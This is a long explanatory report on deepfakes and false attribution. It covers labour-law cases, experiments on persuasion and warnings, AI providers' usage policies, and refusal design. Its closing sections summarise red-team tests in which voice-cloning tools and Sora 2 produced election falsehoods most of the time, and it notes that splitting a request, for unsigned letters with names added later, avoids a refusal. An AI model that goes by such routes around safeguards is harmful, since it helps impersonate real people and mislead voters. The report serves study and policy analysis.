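The same court upheld a stricter approach to employers that year. Judge Pillard (2016), in *Care One at Madison Avenue, LLC v. National Labor Relations Board*, described a mandatory meeting that a New Jersey nursing home held two days before a 2012 union vote. Managers showed a slideshow of employees' photographs to the song "We Are Family", and an administrator then reportedly asked staff to vote no. Managers had told employees that the photographs were for uses such as a Valentine's Day activity. The union lost 58 to 57.

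The board ordered a new election. It also found that the slideshow broke labour law by depicting employees, without their consent, as supporters of the company's campaign, and the court enforced the board's order. The company had committed other violations, including withholding restored health benefits from the workers who could vote, so the slideshow alone did not decide the case.

An employer that generated a video of a real nurse praising life without a union would therefore be in legal trouble even if everyone knew who had made it. Labeling the video "AI-generated" might not help either. Pillard noted that the slideshow lacked a different disclaimer, one telling staff that it did not necessarily reflect the views of the people shown.

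The flyer decisions would give a union more freedom to make the equivalent video. Henriquez's photograph was real, so the board might treat invented speech differently. But if the video carried the union's name, voters would know it was union propaganda, and the forged-document rule might not apply. The board could hold unions to the same consent rule as employers, as the dissenting member in the Henriquez case wanted. Either video would misrepresent the worker, but an employer's use of someone's face is more coercive because the employer also controls their pay.

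### Votes the board does not oversee

None of this would have helped SAG-AFTRA's members, because the board's rule protects the choice of whether to have a union and which one. In a ratification vote, workers who already have a union decide whether to accept a contract, and the union runs the vote itself. In March 2024, for example, SAG-AFTRA (2024) reported that a private election company had certified its members' vote on animation contracts. If the deepfake had swung the 2023 result, there would have been no board election to set aside, and members would have had to turn to the union's own procedures or perhaps a court.

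Union officer elections fall under a different federal law, the Labor-Management Reporting and Disclosure Act of 1959. Members must use the union's internal remedies before they can complain to the Department of Labor, according to a status report by the UAW Monitor. At the UAW, members file a protest with the monitor. Members of the Teamsters union file theirs with an independent election supervisor, who can do anything from posting a notice to disqualifying a candidate, according to TDU's *FAQs*.

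These officials could act against a deepfake more flexibly than the labour board could. The UAW's rules for 2026 prohibited threats and "improper interference", and the latter could plausibly cover a faked withdrawal or endorsement. The organiser who posted the rifle image accepted a two-year suspension from the union and a permanent ban on running for its offices. But such penalties work only against union members and candidates.

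### Consent terms in the actors' contracts

The contract criticized in the deepfake contained the union's first comprehensive terms on AI in film and television. According to the America's Work Force Union Podcast, no contract before 2023 gave performers control over AI uses of their face, voice, body or performance. The union won the principle that a studio must get a performer's informed consent to make a digital replica and must pay fairly for it.

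The 2026 contract keeps that requirement and treats a replica's work as the performer's own labour. A studio that wants to use a synthetic performer must also notify the union and show that the synthetic performer adds significant value over both a human actor and a replica of one. This opens a bargaining period of about 26 days, and a studio that goes ahead without agreement risks arbitration with potentially unlimited damages. Members approved the contract with 91.4% of the vote on a turnout of 19.3%, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*.

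These terms bind the companies that signed the contract and give the union a way to enforce them. SAG-AFTRA relied on a similar relationship with a subsidiary of Epic Games in May 2025, when it filed a labour-board charge against the subsidiary over an AI version of James Earl Jones's Darth Vader voice in the video game Fortnite. The company said Jones's estate had approved. According to Fisher Phillips' *The Dark Side of Labor Law*, the union complained that the company had not bargained before replacing actors' work.

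Whoever made the Crabtree-Ireland video had no contract with the union and, as far as anyone knows, employed none of its members, so had no duty to bargain with it. Crabtree-Ireland acknowledges this limit. He said the 2026 contract does not ban synthetic performers outright partly because the union could not enforce a ban against AI companies outside its reach. Instagram removed the video voluntarily, and he has used the episode to argue for the NO FAKES Act, which would give anyone copied this way a legal way to demand removal.

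## Do false attributions change beliefs or votes?

A false attribution can lead people to believe that the person said the words, change their opinion of that person, change their view of the issue, or vote or buy differently. One effect can occur without the others. For example, a viewer can recognize a fake and still think less of the politician in it, or believe it and still vote as they would have anyway.

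Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign participants to see different versions of a message and compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, a large gap between groups is probably due to the message. But participants have to sit through the message, often know nothing else about the subject, and usually answer within minutes.

### Believing that the person said it

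WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two experiments that Barari, Lucas and Munger ran in autumn 2020 with 5,724 people. In one, participants saw a Facebook-like feed of real stories about the Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about candidate Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, fake audio, text or a skit by an impersonator. The video deceived 42% of viewers, no more than the other formats. Participants were also more willing to doubt a scandal that reflected badly on their own party, regardless of the evidence.

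*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* reports a similar result with political deepfakes that a first-year undergraduate quickly made using online tools. The 443 participants received invented scandals as video, synthetic audio or text. The deepfakes planted false memories of the scandals, but they were not consistently more effective than simple text. A forger may therefore gain little by making a video instead of typing a false quotation.

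Fake video may have become somewhat more convincing since 2020. In a Utah Valley University study, *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security* (Amacher, Banner and colleagues, 2026), 58.7% of people who watched an AI-made video thought it was real, even after learning that it might not be. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 42%, because the Utah participants judged whether a video was genuine, not whether a scandal had happened.

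Labels can help people remember what was fake. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), participants accurately recalled whether statements by Joe Biden had come from videos labelled "actual" or "deepfake". Those who disapproved of Biden were better at remembering that a statement came from a deepfake. If this holds more widely, labels would work less well against fake endorsements, because forgers aim those at people who like the supposed endorser.

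### Opinions of the person

A fake can damage its victim even when it fails to convince people. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment for which the communication researcher Michael Hameleers and three colleagues recruited more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands in 2021. Participants watched either a genuine political address or a manipulated one. The American fake showed Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, sympathising with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. The Dutch fake showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an anti-immigrant speech.

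Viewers found the fake videos much less believable than the real addresses, but their opinions of both politicians still fell, most of all among people who had supported them. A fact-check made viewers even less likely to believe the video but did not improve their opinion of the politician. In the United States, seeing the fake twice lowered opinions further. Most of the drop had faded in both countries by the end of the week.

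The fakes had visible glitches and showed the politicians saying things that were wildly out of character. A more plausible fake would probably fool more people, so it might affect reputations more or for longer.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested more directly whether a warning removes a deepfake's influence. They made their own videos so that participants could not have seen them before. In the first two experiments, a fictional local official called John Carter seemed to have been secretly filmed in a bar admitting that he had taken a bribe. A control group watched a version in which the noise of a slot machine covered the incriminating words.

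Participants then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". In the first experiment, which had 175 participants, those who saw the deepfake after a specific warning that it was fake averaged 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group. The gap was 0.96 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread), which is large for a psychology experiment. The second experiment had 275 participants and also tested a general warning that deepfakes exist and a real recording of an actor playing Carter.

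| What participants saw | Average guilt rating | Judged Carter guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|
| Control, with the confession covered by noise | −0.29 | 10.4% |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 86.5% |
| Deepfake, general warning | 0.73 | 62.5% |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 | 47.1% |
| Real video, no warning | 2.18 | 89.7% |
| Real video, general warning | 1.49 | 82.1% |
| Real video, specific but false warning | 1.29 | 65.8% |

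Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points over the control. With the specific warning, the increase was 0.91 points, so the warning removed a little over 60% of the effect. Some people may have disbelieved the warning, but that does not explain all of the remaining effect, because the average was still 0.43 among warned participants who said they thought the video was a deepfake.

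A third experiment, with 223 people in Britain, used a deepfake in which a vegan influencer seemed to confess to eating meat. Of the viewers given a specific warning, 56% still judged her guilty because of the deepfake, compared with 87.5% of those given no warning.

The main weakness of these experiments is that Carter is fictional. Participants had to judge him from a fake video inside a made-up story, and some may have treated the confession as part of the plot. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Voters who see a fake of a real senator have other information about her and can look for more. But the results for Pelosi and Buma, who are real politicians, are in the same direction, so the fictional set-up probably doesn't fully explain the effect.

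### Trusted speakers

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a false endorsement by someone the audience trusts. In each of two experiments, 1,250 people in Britain read about a fictional hit-and-run. Most then watched a deepfake of a woman on a podcast naming a local politician as the driver, while a control group saw no video.

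In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as "Dr Anjali Patel", a respected local GP, or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. Participants thought the politician was guiltier when the doctor accused him. The speaker's reputation explained about 10% of the variation in guilt ratings, after allowing for the other factors tested, while the presence of a warning explained 6%.

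The doctor's reputation made the accusation more persuasive, but participants were no less likely to think her video was a deepfake. This suggests that a false endorsement using a respected name can still influence people who suspect it is fake.

The warning also worked better on the doctor's video than on the socialite's, probably because the doctor's video had more influence to remove. Some of that influence remained even though participants had seen the warning alone on the screen for at least five seconds. A faint label in the corner of a campaign ad, like the one on the Republican ad about James Talarico, would probably do less.

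This still differs from a fake endorsement by a real public figure. The doctor was a stranger whose reputation came from a short introduction, and she was accusing someone, not supporting a candidate or product. Followers of a well-known person would trust that person more, but they would also know the person's views and might notice if the endorsement contradicted them.

In Spearing and colleagues' first experiment, the same woman spoke with either a British or an Indian accent, and the British participants found the Indian-accented version more convincing. The researchers suggest that people spot flaws in synthetic speech more easily when they know the accent.

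### Views of the issue

The evidence that false attributions change people's views on issues is weaker. In Hameleers' experiment, participants thought less of Pelosi but did not become more sympathetic to the Capitol riot. That is unsurprising for such an extreme message. Falsely attributing a modest change of position to a trusted politician might have persuaded more people.

Amacher and colleagues asked 632 Americans how they would vote on a fictional housing-assistance measure. Each then watched one of four videos, real or AI-made and for or against the measure, and answered again. Nielson (2026) reports in *‘You can’t tell’* that about 50% of those who saw a real speaker changed their opinion, compared with about 55% of those who saw a synthetic one. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that deepfakes influence voters "just as effectively as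 real media".

That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. If half the participants saw each kind of video, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly

0.05 ± 1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50/316 + 0.55 × 0.45/316) ≈ 0.05 ± 0.08

The share of people who changed their opinions could therefore have been anywhere from about 3 percentage points lower with the synthetic videos than with the real ones to about 13 points higher. The study rules out a large disadvantage for AI-made speakers but doesn't establish that they and real speakers are equally persuasive.

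It is also unclear how much either kind of video persuaded anyone. Amacher and colleagues describe no group that answered twice without watching a video, and some people give a different answer the second time anyway. They also measured the size of each change but not its direction, so a viewer who was annoyed by the video and turned against its position counted as influenced. They did not present the speaker as a known figure, so the study tested the effect of a synthetic presenter, not the effect of using a real person's reputation. An experiment on false endorsements would need to attribute the same argument to a trusted real person and to a stranger, and compare the effects.

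*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,601 Americans, helps to explain why labels may not change people's views. According to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*, everyone assigned to a given topic, such as paying college athletes, read the same message. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The AI label did not make the message less persuasive. This is fairly sensible, since an argument for paying athletes is equally good whoever wrote it. The value of an endorsement, however, depends on the endorser having made it.

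### What a disclaimer costs the sponsor

AI labels seem to harm the ad's sponsor. For *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), Marketplace interviewed Scott Brennen of New York University, whose team showed people ads for invented candidates. Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* reports that viewers reacted badly to the disclaimers, which hurt the sponsor even when the ad attacked an opponent.

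The American Association of Political Consultants Foundation tested two versions of a mock mayoral ad, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. Both had the same script, but one contained no AI material and the other used AI for the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Respondents saw one version, with or without the line "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", and recorded their reactions moment by moment.

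Approval fell sharply when the disclaimer appeared, even on the ad made without AI. Viewers also paid closer attention to the ad from that point. Disclaimers in large type lowered trust, but many people did not notice the ones in small type. People more familiar with technology reacted less strongly.

Political consultants have an interest in showing that disclaimers are unfair to them, and Campaigns & Elections doesn't report the sample size or effect size. But the finding is consistent with the New York University study. It also gives campaigns a reason to print the disclaimer as small as the rules permit, which may partly explain why some of the 2026 labels were so hard to see.

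The experiments on disclaimers and warnings measured different things, and their results are compatible. A label can make viewers distrust the sponsor without undoing the harm the video did to the person in it. A labelled deepfake of an opponent could therefore hurt both candidates, and which one loses more would depend on the race.

### Votes and purchases

Researchers can ask people how they intend to vote, but few experiments can observe how they actually vote. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, fake scandals reduced stated voting intention by up to 20%, but participants answered before the politician could respond or other news could distract them. Given how quickly the damage to Pelosi and Buma faded, a single fake seen in March probably loses a candidate few votes in November. But the effect has no time to fade if a fake is released the day before the vote, and an ad that runs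 for months keeps renewing it.

It is tempting to settle the question by looking at who won in the 2026 midterms, but a win or a loss can't measure an ad's effect. If Y₁ is a candidate's vote share with the ad on air and Y₀ is the share the same candidate would have received without it, the effect is

Y₁ − Y₀

When a deepfake circulates before an election, no one can observe how the vote would have gone without it. A candidate who won by five points might otherwise have won by seven, and one who lost might have lost anyway.

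Talarico's Senate race in Texas shows why it is hard to isolate the effect of fakes on votes. Several groups ran AI ads against him over eight months, and he responded with ads of his own. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) describes one of his ads, in which he walks past television sets playing the Republican attacks and denies them. Another carries the line "Made by humans, not AI". The result therefore reflects any harm from the fakes, any benefit from his replies, and the ordinary effects of money, party and the opposing candidate.

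Comparing many races doesn't solve the problem either. Campaigns tend to spend where they expect a close result, so races with AI ads differ from the others before any ad appears. Since most of the AI ads came from the Republican side, a good or bad year for Republicans would look like an effect of the technology.

A field experiment would avoid this by choosing at random which areas or households receive an ad. The necessary numbers are large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of δ in vote share at the usual 5% significance level, a survey of individual voters needs about

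n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

people in each group, where p is the expected vote share. For an evenly divided electorate and a one-point effect, that comes to about 39,000 people per group. If only a third of the people assigned to receive the ad actually saw it, the average effect would shrink to a third of a point and the requirement would rise ninefold, to about 350,000. Assigning whole areas at random would let researchers use official results, but neighbours tend to vote alike, so they would need a great many areas.

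To isolate the effect of the fake Talarico, a study would need to compare areas that saw no ad, areas that saw his old posts as plain text, and areas that saw the deepfake reading them. It would be unethical for researchers to create a new fake of a real candidate for this purpose, but they could ask a sponsor that already planned to run one to withhold it from randomly chosen areas. A platform could do the same without the sponsor's help, since its software already selects which ads each user sees.

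For purchases, documented losses, like those of the Canadian air force recruiter's colleagues, are better evidence than average survey results. Scammers need very few buyers, so a survey could find no average change in buying intentions even if some people lost money.

### The liar's dividend

Fakes may also help people who really did say something embarrassing, by letting them dismiss genuine evidence as an AI fake. This advantage is called the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real scandals involving politicians and then read invented responses attributed to those politicians.

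Some of these responses exploited uncertainty by suggesting that nobody can tell what is true any more. Others rallied supporters by blaming the story on opponents who "would say anything to hurt me", as quoted in EGAP's *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*. The researchers compared support for the politician after these claims with support after silence, an apology or a simple denial.

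Both strategies raised support when participants had read about the scandal. They worked better than silence or an apology, and at least as well as a simple denial. The benefit appeared among supporters of both parties. But calling the scandal fake was largely ineffective when participants had seen it on video.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) call the video results inconclusive, because there were some signs that rallying supporters worked even against video. They also point out that the explanation offered for the gap between video and text, that people readily believe what they see, is an assumption. Schiff and colleagues had released their results by 2023, when convincing deepfakes were rarer. If people come to trust video no more than text, a false denial may start to work against both.

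In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, Carter's average guilt rating fell from 2.18 to 1.29 when a warning wrongly described the real recording of him as a deepfake. The equivalent drop in their third experiment was smaller and not statistically significant. In both experiments, the warning seemed to come from the platform and not from the accused person, who has an obvious motive to lie. A politician caught on camera might therefore gain more from persuading a platform to label the recording a deepfake than from denying it.

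### Deception or general distrust?

*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* describes two dangers that researchers often weigh against each other: people may believe fakes, or they may stop believing genuine recordings. Which danger is greater matters for policy because a remedy for one can worsen the other. For example, frequent warnings might protect people from fakes but make them doubt everything.

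One argument that distrust is the greater harm is that it affects more people. A fake misleads only those who see and believe it, whereas doubt about video affects everyone who relies on a recording, including courts and journalists. Experiments offer some support for this. A general warning that deepfakes exist lowered Carter's guilt rating even when the confession was real, although it didn't make participants more likely to call the video fake. Warned participants in Spearing and colleagues' second experiment also trusted the accompanying voiceover less, and the consultants' disclaimer reduced trust in an ad that contained no AI.

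In all three cases, though, a warning or label caused the doubt, rather than exposure to fakes. Schiff and colleagues found that false claims of misinformation did not reduce general trust in the media. This is only modestly reassuring, because a short experiment could easily miss a loss of trust that builds over years. For now, the evidence of direct harm to the person depicted is stronger, and it suggests that warnings should name a particular fake rather than tell people to distrust video in general.

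However, most viewers in Hameleers' experiment doubted the videos of Pelosi and Buma and still thought less of the two politicians, so "deception" is not quite the right name for that direct harm. Keeping the videos from spreading might have protected the politicians, but teaching the public to recognise fakes or publishing a fact-check would not have.

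## What do AI providers refuse to make in a real person's name?

Warnings and fact-checks undo only part of a fake's damage, so it is better to stop the fake before anyone sees it. AI providers, the companies that run these systems, get the earliest chance to do so, because a forger who uses their services has to send them a request. The large providers each publish a usage policy that sets rules for users, but those rules don't prevent the system from making the content. Preventing that takes a refusal, in which the model declines the request in its response or a filter blocks it, and providers have no reliable way to refuse much of what they forbid.

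### The written rules

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the most detailed wording. Its current *Usage Policy* forbids impersonating real people "to falsely attribute content or mislead audiences about its origin", but exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction. A separate election rule covers content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, official, campaign or news outlet, including fabricated statements and endorsements. Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) describes an earlier ban on all campaigning and lobbying. The current policy, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to the tracking service ConductAtlas, has no such ban and targets deception instead.

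OpenAI still restricts political campaigning, even when it is honest. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit impersonation, political campaigning, lobbying and the use of a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as messaging at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may use ChatGPT to plan events or help draft a speech that a person will deliver, but not to produce campaign emails, robocalls or tailored messages, even if staff review each message before it goes out. The prohibited uses also include fake endorsements, testimonials, voter letters and comments.

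Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, last changed on 17 December 2024, bars impersonating anyone "living or dead" without explicit disclosure, but only if the user does it "in order to deceive". Covering the dead would matter for videos like those of the late Karunanidhi in Tamil Nadu. The condition about intent is harder to apply, since few users who intend to deceive say so in the request.

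xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI. In a policy dated 14 August, SpaceXSI (2026) prohibits deceptively impersonating a real person, portraying someone in a false light, and falsifying endorsements or signatures. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* covers a family of models that anyone can download, released in April 2025. It forbids impersonating someone without their consent or a legal right to do so, and also bars fake reviews.

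| Provider | Date of rules | False endorsements | Parody | Honest campaign messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 November 2026 | Barred by name | No written exception | Barred at scale |
| Anthropic | 12 November 2026 | Barred by name | Allowed if clearly disclosed | No ban |
| Google | 17 December 2024 | Barred as deceptive impersonation | Allowed if disclosed | No ban |
| SpaceXSI | 14 August 2026 | Barred by name | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
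| Meta (Llama 4) | April 2025 | Barred as impersonation | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The voice company ElevenLabs relies more on technical checks. Its Prohibited Use Policy of 9 October covers text, images, video and sound, and counts a failed attempt to break the rules as a violation (ElevenLabs, 2026). Fortune (2024) reported that the company at the time allowed clones of politicians if listeners could clearly tell they were hearing a parody.

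Most of these rules prohibit deception in any medium. OpenAI's likeness rule is a partial exception because it specifically covers photorealistic images and voice, but leaves invented text to the general ban on impersonation. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) was stricter about pictures and prohibited users from editing an image of any real person without explicit consent. Read literally, that would forbid even obvious jokes, such as adding a moustache to a photograph of a president.

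The current OpenAI and Anthropic policies took effect after the midterm elections of 3 November, but OpenAI's campaign ban was already in place. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) restated the ban on 20 October and said it covered images and video. Any campaign that used OpenAI's tools to make one of the autumn's attack ads therefore broke the company's rules, even if the ad carried a disclaimer.

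### Instructions to the model

Usage policies set out what people may do. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish documents on how their models should behave, and these documents affect what a model does when a request is unclear.

In its Model Spec of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) commits not to let its models be used for manipulation at scale or for "eroding participation in civic processes". The document ranks instructions by authority, starting with OpenAI's fixed rules, then its adjustable rules, the instructions of the developer who built the application, the user's instructions and, last, default behaviours. A developer could tell the model that everyone using its application works for a particular senator, and the model would normally follow instructions based on that claim, even though it can't check whether the claim is true. OpenAI acknowledges that in applications built by others, the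 model can't determine whether there is a separate end user or what that person does with the output. It also says that its released models do not yet fully match the document.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists two relevant rules from the February 2025 version. One barred models from facilitating "the targeted manipulation of political views". The other required them always to speak in the preset voice, which would stop a voice assistant from answering as a politician just because a user asked.

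Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the reply that would work best across all of them. The constitution's honesty rules cover what Claude sincerely asserts, not writing that both sides understand to be something else, such as a persuasive essay. By that standard, Claude does not lie when it drafts an endorsement for a senator. Whether it should write the draft depends on what people who request such drafts are likely to do with them.

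### Where a refusal can happen

A provider can stop a forgery when the user uploads a recording or photograph, when the request arrives, when the model responds, or when a filter checks the output. After that, it can only penalize the user's account.

ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections*, written for the 2026 elections, describes two checks on uploads. A blocklist called No Go Voices screens each sample for officials, candidates, celebrities and other well-known people. Voice CAPTCHA compares the sample with a live recording of the user reading a script that the system has just generated, so an old recording of the victim won't pass. ElevenLabs does not explain how the comparison works, but speaker embeddings, the lists of numbers that describe a voice, would suit both tasks. If s(a, b) measures how alike two embeddings are, a service could accept an upload when

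s(u, r) ≥ τ₁, and s(u, bᵢ) < τ₂ for every i

Here u is the uploaded sample, r is the live reading, and each bᵢ is a voice on the blocklist. A high cut-off τ₁ stops more impostors but also rejects people whose voices have changed. Bobby Rush and Jennifer Wexton wanted copies of their voices as they were before an illness, so their live readings might not have matched the old recordings. A low cut-off τ₂ catches poorer recordings of a blocked politician but also rejects ordinary people who sound like one.

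One Meta AI feature makes pictures of users from photographs they upload. Software compares the faces to check whether they belong to one person, and Meta makes users promise that the photos show only themselves. Comparing the photos would not detect a user who uploaded two pictures of the same stranger, so this check is weaker than a live reading unless Meta also captures the user's face at the time.

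Anthropic uses automatic safeguards that can block some outputs, and tells users that a block does not by itself mean they broke a rule. OpenAI has used an intermediate measure since October 2026 for requests for images that show election interference or might discourage voting. It produces cartoon-like illustrations, which are harder to pass off as footage. This does not help with false quotations, because a cartoon can still attribute words to someone who never said them.

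Providers ban accounts last, usually after the fake has reached its audience. ElevenLabs banned the account behind the fake Biden recording, Fortune reported, but only after the robocall had gone out. Bans may still deter people who expect to use a service again. Under Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, repeated violations can lead to restrictions on the user's whole Google account, which would hurt more than losing a chatbot. ElevenLabs also designs its systems to trace generated audio to the account that made it, which may give investigators a lead.

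### The senator's staff and the impostor

Suppose a user asks a model to write an endorsement of a housing measure in the name of a particular senator. The senator's speechwriter and an impostor could send the same request, and nothing in it would show whether she had agreed to the endorsement. The model could ask, but an impostor could lie about working for her.

The provider therefore has to choose one response for both. Let q be the share of such requests that come from impostors, H the harm that refusing one impostor prevents, and C the cost of refusing one honest user. Refusing everyone does more good than harm only if

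qH > (1 − q)C

If one request in a hundred comes from an impostor, refusing them all is justified only if the harm prevented per impostor is more than 99 times the harm done to each honest user. Nobody has published the actual share of impostors, but this comparison shows why text and voice deserve different treatment. A refusal can prevent much less harm than the fake would do, because the impostor may not need the help. Someone refused 150 words of text can write them himself, but few people can imitate a senator's voice, so a refusal to clone it is harder to get around.

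It seems reasonable, then, for a model to draft a single written endorsement for anyone who doesn't reveal a plan to deceive, but to require proof before cloning a voice. The model could also head the draft "for the senator's approval". An impostor would delete the line, but it wouldn't burden honest staff and might stop a colleague from releasing the text too early. Bulk writing needs a different rule, because most forgers wouldn't write a thousand distinct letters by hand. OpenAI's focus on scale therefore makes sense, even though it also restricts honest campaigns.

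In January 2024 OpenAI removed the account of Delphi, a start-up that had built a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action* reports that Delphi built the bot for a super PAC, an independent fundraising group, that supported Phillips. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Bans Developer Of Bot That Impersonated US Congressman Dean Phillips* quotes a spokeswoman who cited the rules against both campaigning and "impersonating an individual without consent". The campaigning rule would have been enough to remove the bot even if Phillips had consented to it.

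### Five requests under the published rules

A comedian wants a video of a governor singing a love song to a pothole, with "parody" on screen throughout. Google and Anthropic would allow it under their disclosure rules. OpenAI's likeness rule would also allow it, because nobody would take it as authentic, but mass-producing versions to defeat the governor at the next election would be prohibited campaigning. SpaceXSI bans only *deceptive* impersonation, so it may allow the song, but it also bans portraying people in a false light and does not specify whether a joke can do that. ElevenLabs' written rules may matter less than its blocklist, which is designed to reject a governor's voice whatever the script.

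Suppose a senator's aide asks an AI to draft an endorsement that the senator will read and approve. OpenAI expressly allows help with remarks that a person will deliver. But if the aide wants to text the endorsement to every voter in the state, it becomes barred campaign messaging, even though the senator has fully consented. Anthropic's election rule applies to content that *falsely* appears to come from an official, so it doesn't cover an approved endorsement. None of the policies explains how an aide should show that the senator agreed.

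A campaign might ask for a realistic video of an opponent reciting his real posts, with a small "AI generated" label, as in the Republican advertisement about James Talarico. OpenAI would bar the finished ad as campaigning, and probably also as a confusing use of the opponent's likeness, since a forensic expert at first missed the label on the Talarico ad. Google requires "explicit disclosure" but doesn't say how large the disclosure must be or how long it must stay on screen.

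Anthropic bans "fabricated statements, endorsements, or synthetic media not disclosed as synthetic". The last four words could apply to all three items or only to the media. If they apply to all three, a label might excuse an invented remark; otherwise it would not. The narrower reading fits the rule's purpose better, because labelling a video as synthetic doesn't tell viewers which words are real. None of the providers has a rule specifically for genuine words in an artificial voice.

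Suppose an advocacy group asks an AI model to write 500 different letters to a regulator, each signed with a name from its membership list. Every provider's rules forbid this if the members don't know about it. The most explicit rules are OpenAI's ban on fake comments and Anthropic's ban on misleading people about how widely a view is held. If each member has answered a few questions and will approve the letter, Anthropic's policy appears to allow it. It might still violate OpenAI's ban on lobbying, but OpenAI's guidance defines only campaigning, not lobbying. In practice, the group could avoid a refusal by asking for unsigned letters and adding the names later.

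Someone might ask for an unlabelled video in which a named local nurse, a private citizen, endorses a ballot measure she has never discussed. This request meets every test of false attribution, and all the providers forbid it in some form. Anthropic's election rule lists candidates, officials, campaigns and news outlets but not ordinary people, so the nurse has to rely on the general impersonation rule.

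She also has the weakest technical protection. Her voice will not be on a blocklist, and a filter that recognises a senator's name would treat hers as fictional, because a name alone does not show that she exists. The live-reading check does not depend on fame, so it would protect her as effectively as it protects a celebrity. Text has no equivalent check, so a model would probably write a testimonial in her name unless the user admitted that it was fake.

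### Sora 2 and permission to use a face

OpenAI tried to build consent into Sora 2, a video generator with sound, which it released on 30 September 2025. In the accompanying app, users could record a short video of themselves to verify their identity and create a "cameo" that others could place in new scenes. Users chose who could use their cameo and could withdraw permission later. OpenAI said it would block depictions of living public figures who had not created a cameo.

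That protection failed almost immediately. Videos appeared with the voice and likeness of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had not opted in, and he took the matter to the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October, Cranston, the union, OpenAI and several talent-agency bodies issued a joint statement. In it, OpenAI expressed regret for what it called unintentional generations, said it had strengthened its safeguards for people who had not given permission, and repeated its support for the NO FAKES Act. Cranston thanked the company for improving the safeguards. A few days earlier, OpenAI had paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request, after users made disrespectful videos of him. Its initial block on public figures had not covered historical ones.

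The episode showed that permission systems are limited, because a cameo records one person's consent but does not remove anyone else's face from what the model learned in training. A model trained on enough footage of a famous actor may produce his likeness from a description alone. The provider then has to recognise him in the request or the finished video and block it, which is much harder when the person is not famous and has no cameo. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora, so there is no long public record of how well the revised safeguards worked.

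### What tests have found

Most independent tests have found that safeguards often fail, though few of the tests are recent. In 2024, for *Attack of the Voice Clones*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, asked six voice-cloning tools for five false statements about elections in the voice of each of eight American and European politicians. It got a convincing clip in 193 of 240 tests, or 80%. This comes close to measuring false attribution directly, but the tools have changed since.

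In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. ElevenLabs was one of the six assessed. The finding is about the companies' safeguards, not how often cloning attempts succeed, so a company that only asks users to tick a box fails this kind of test even if every user ticks it truthfully.

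NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested Sora 2 on 20 false claims in October 2025. The system produced videos supporting 16 of them, or 80%. With so few tests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. Many of the claims concerned invented events, which a video can depict without attributing words to a real person. The result shows weak safeguards against deception in general, but is weaker evidence about the use of real people's likenesses.

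Providers' own tests give much better results. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes 300 harmful election requests paired with 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, which is all but one. Zero failures in 300 harmful requests does not mean a failure rate of zero. The highest rate p that is reasonably compatible with the result solves

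(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives about 1%. That is still a strong result, if the requests resemble what forgers send. A dishonest user is unlikely to announce the dishonesty, however, and the senator's endorsement would not fit easily into either half of the test.

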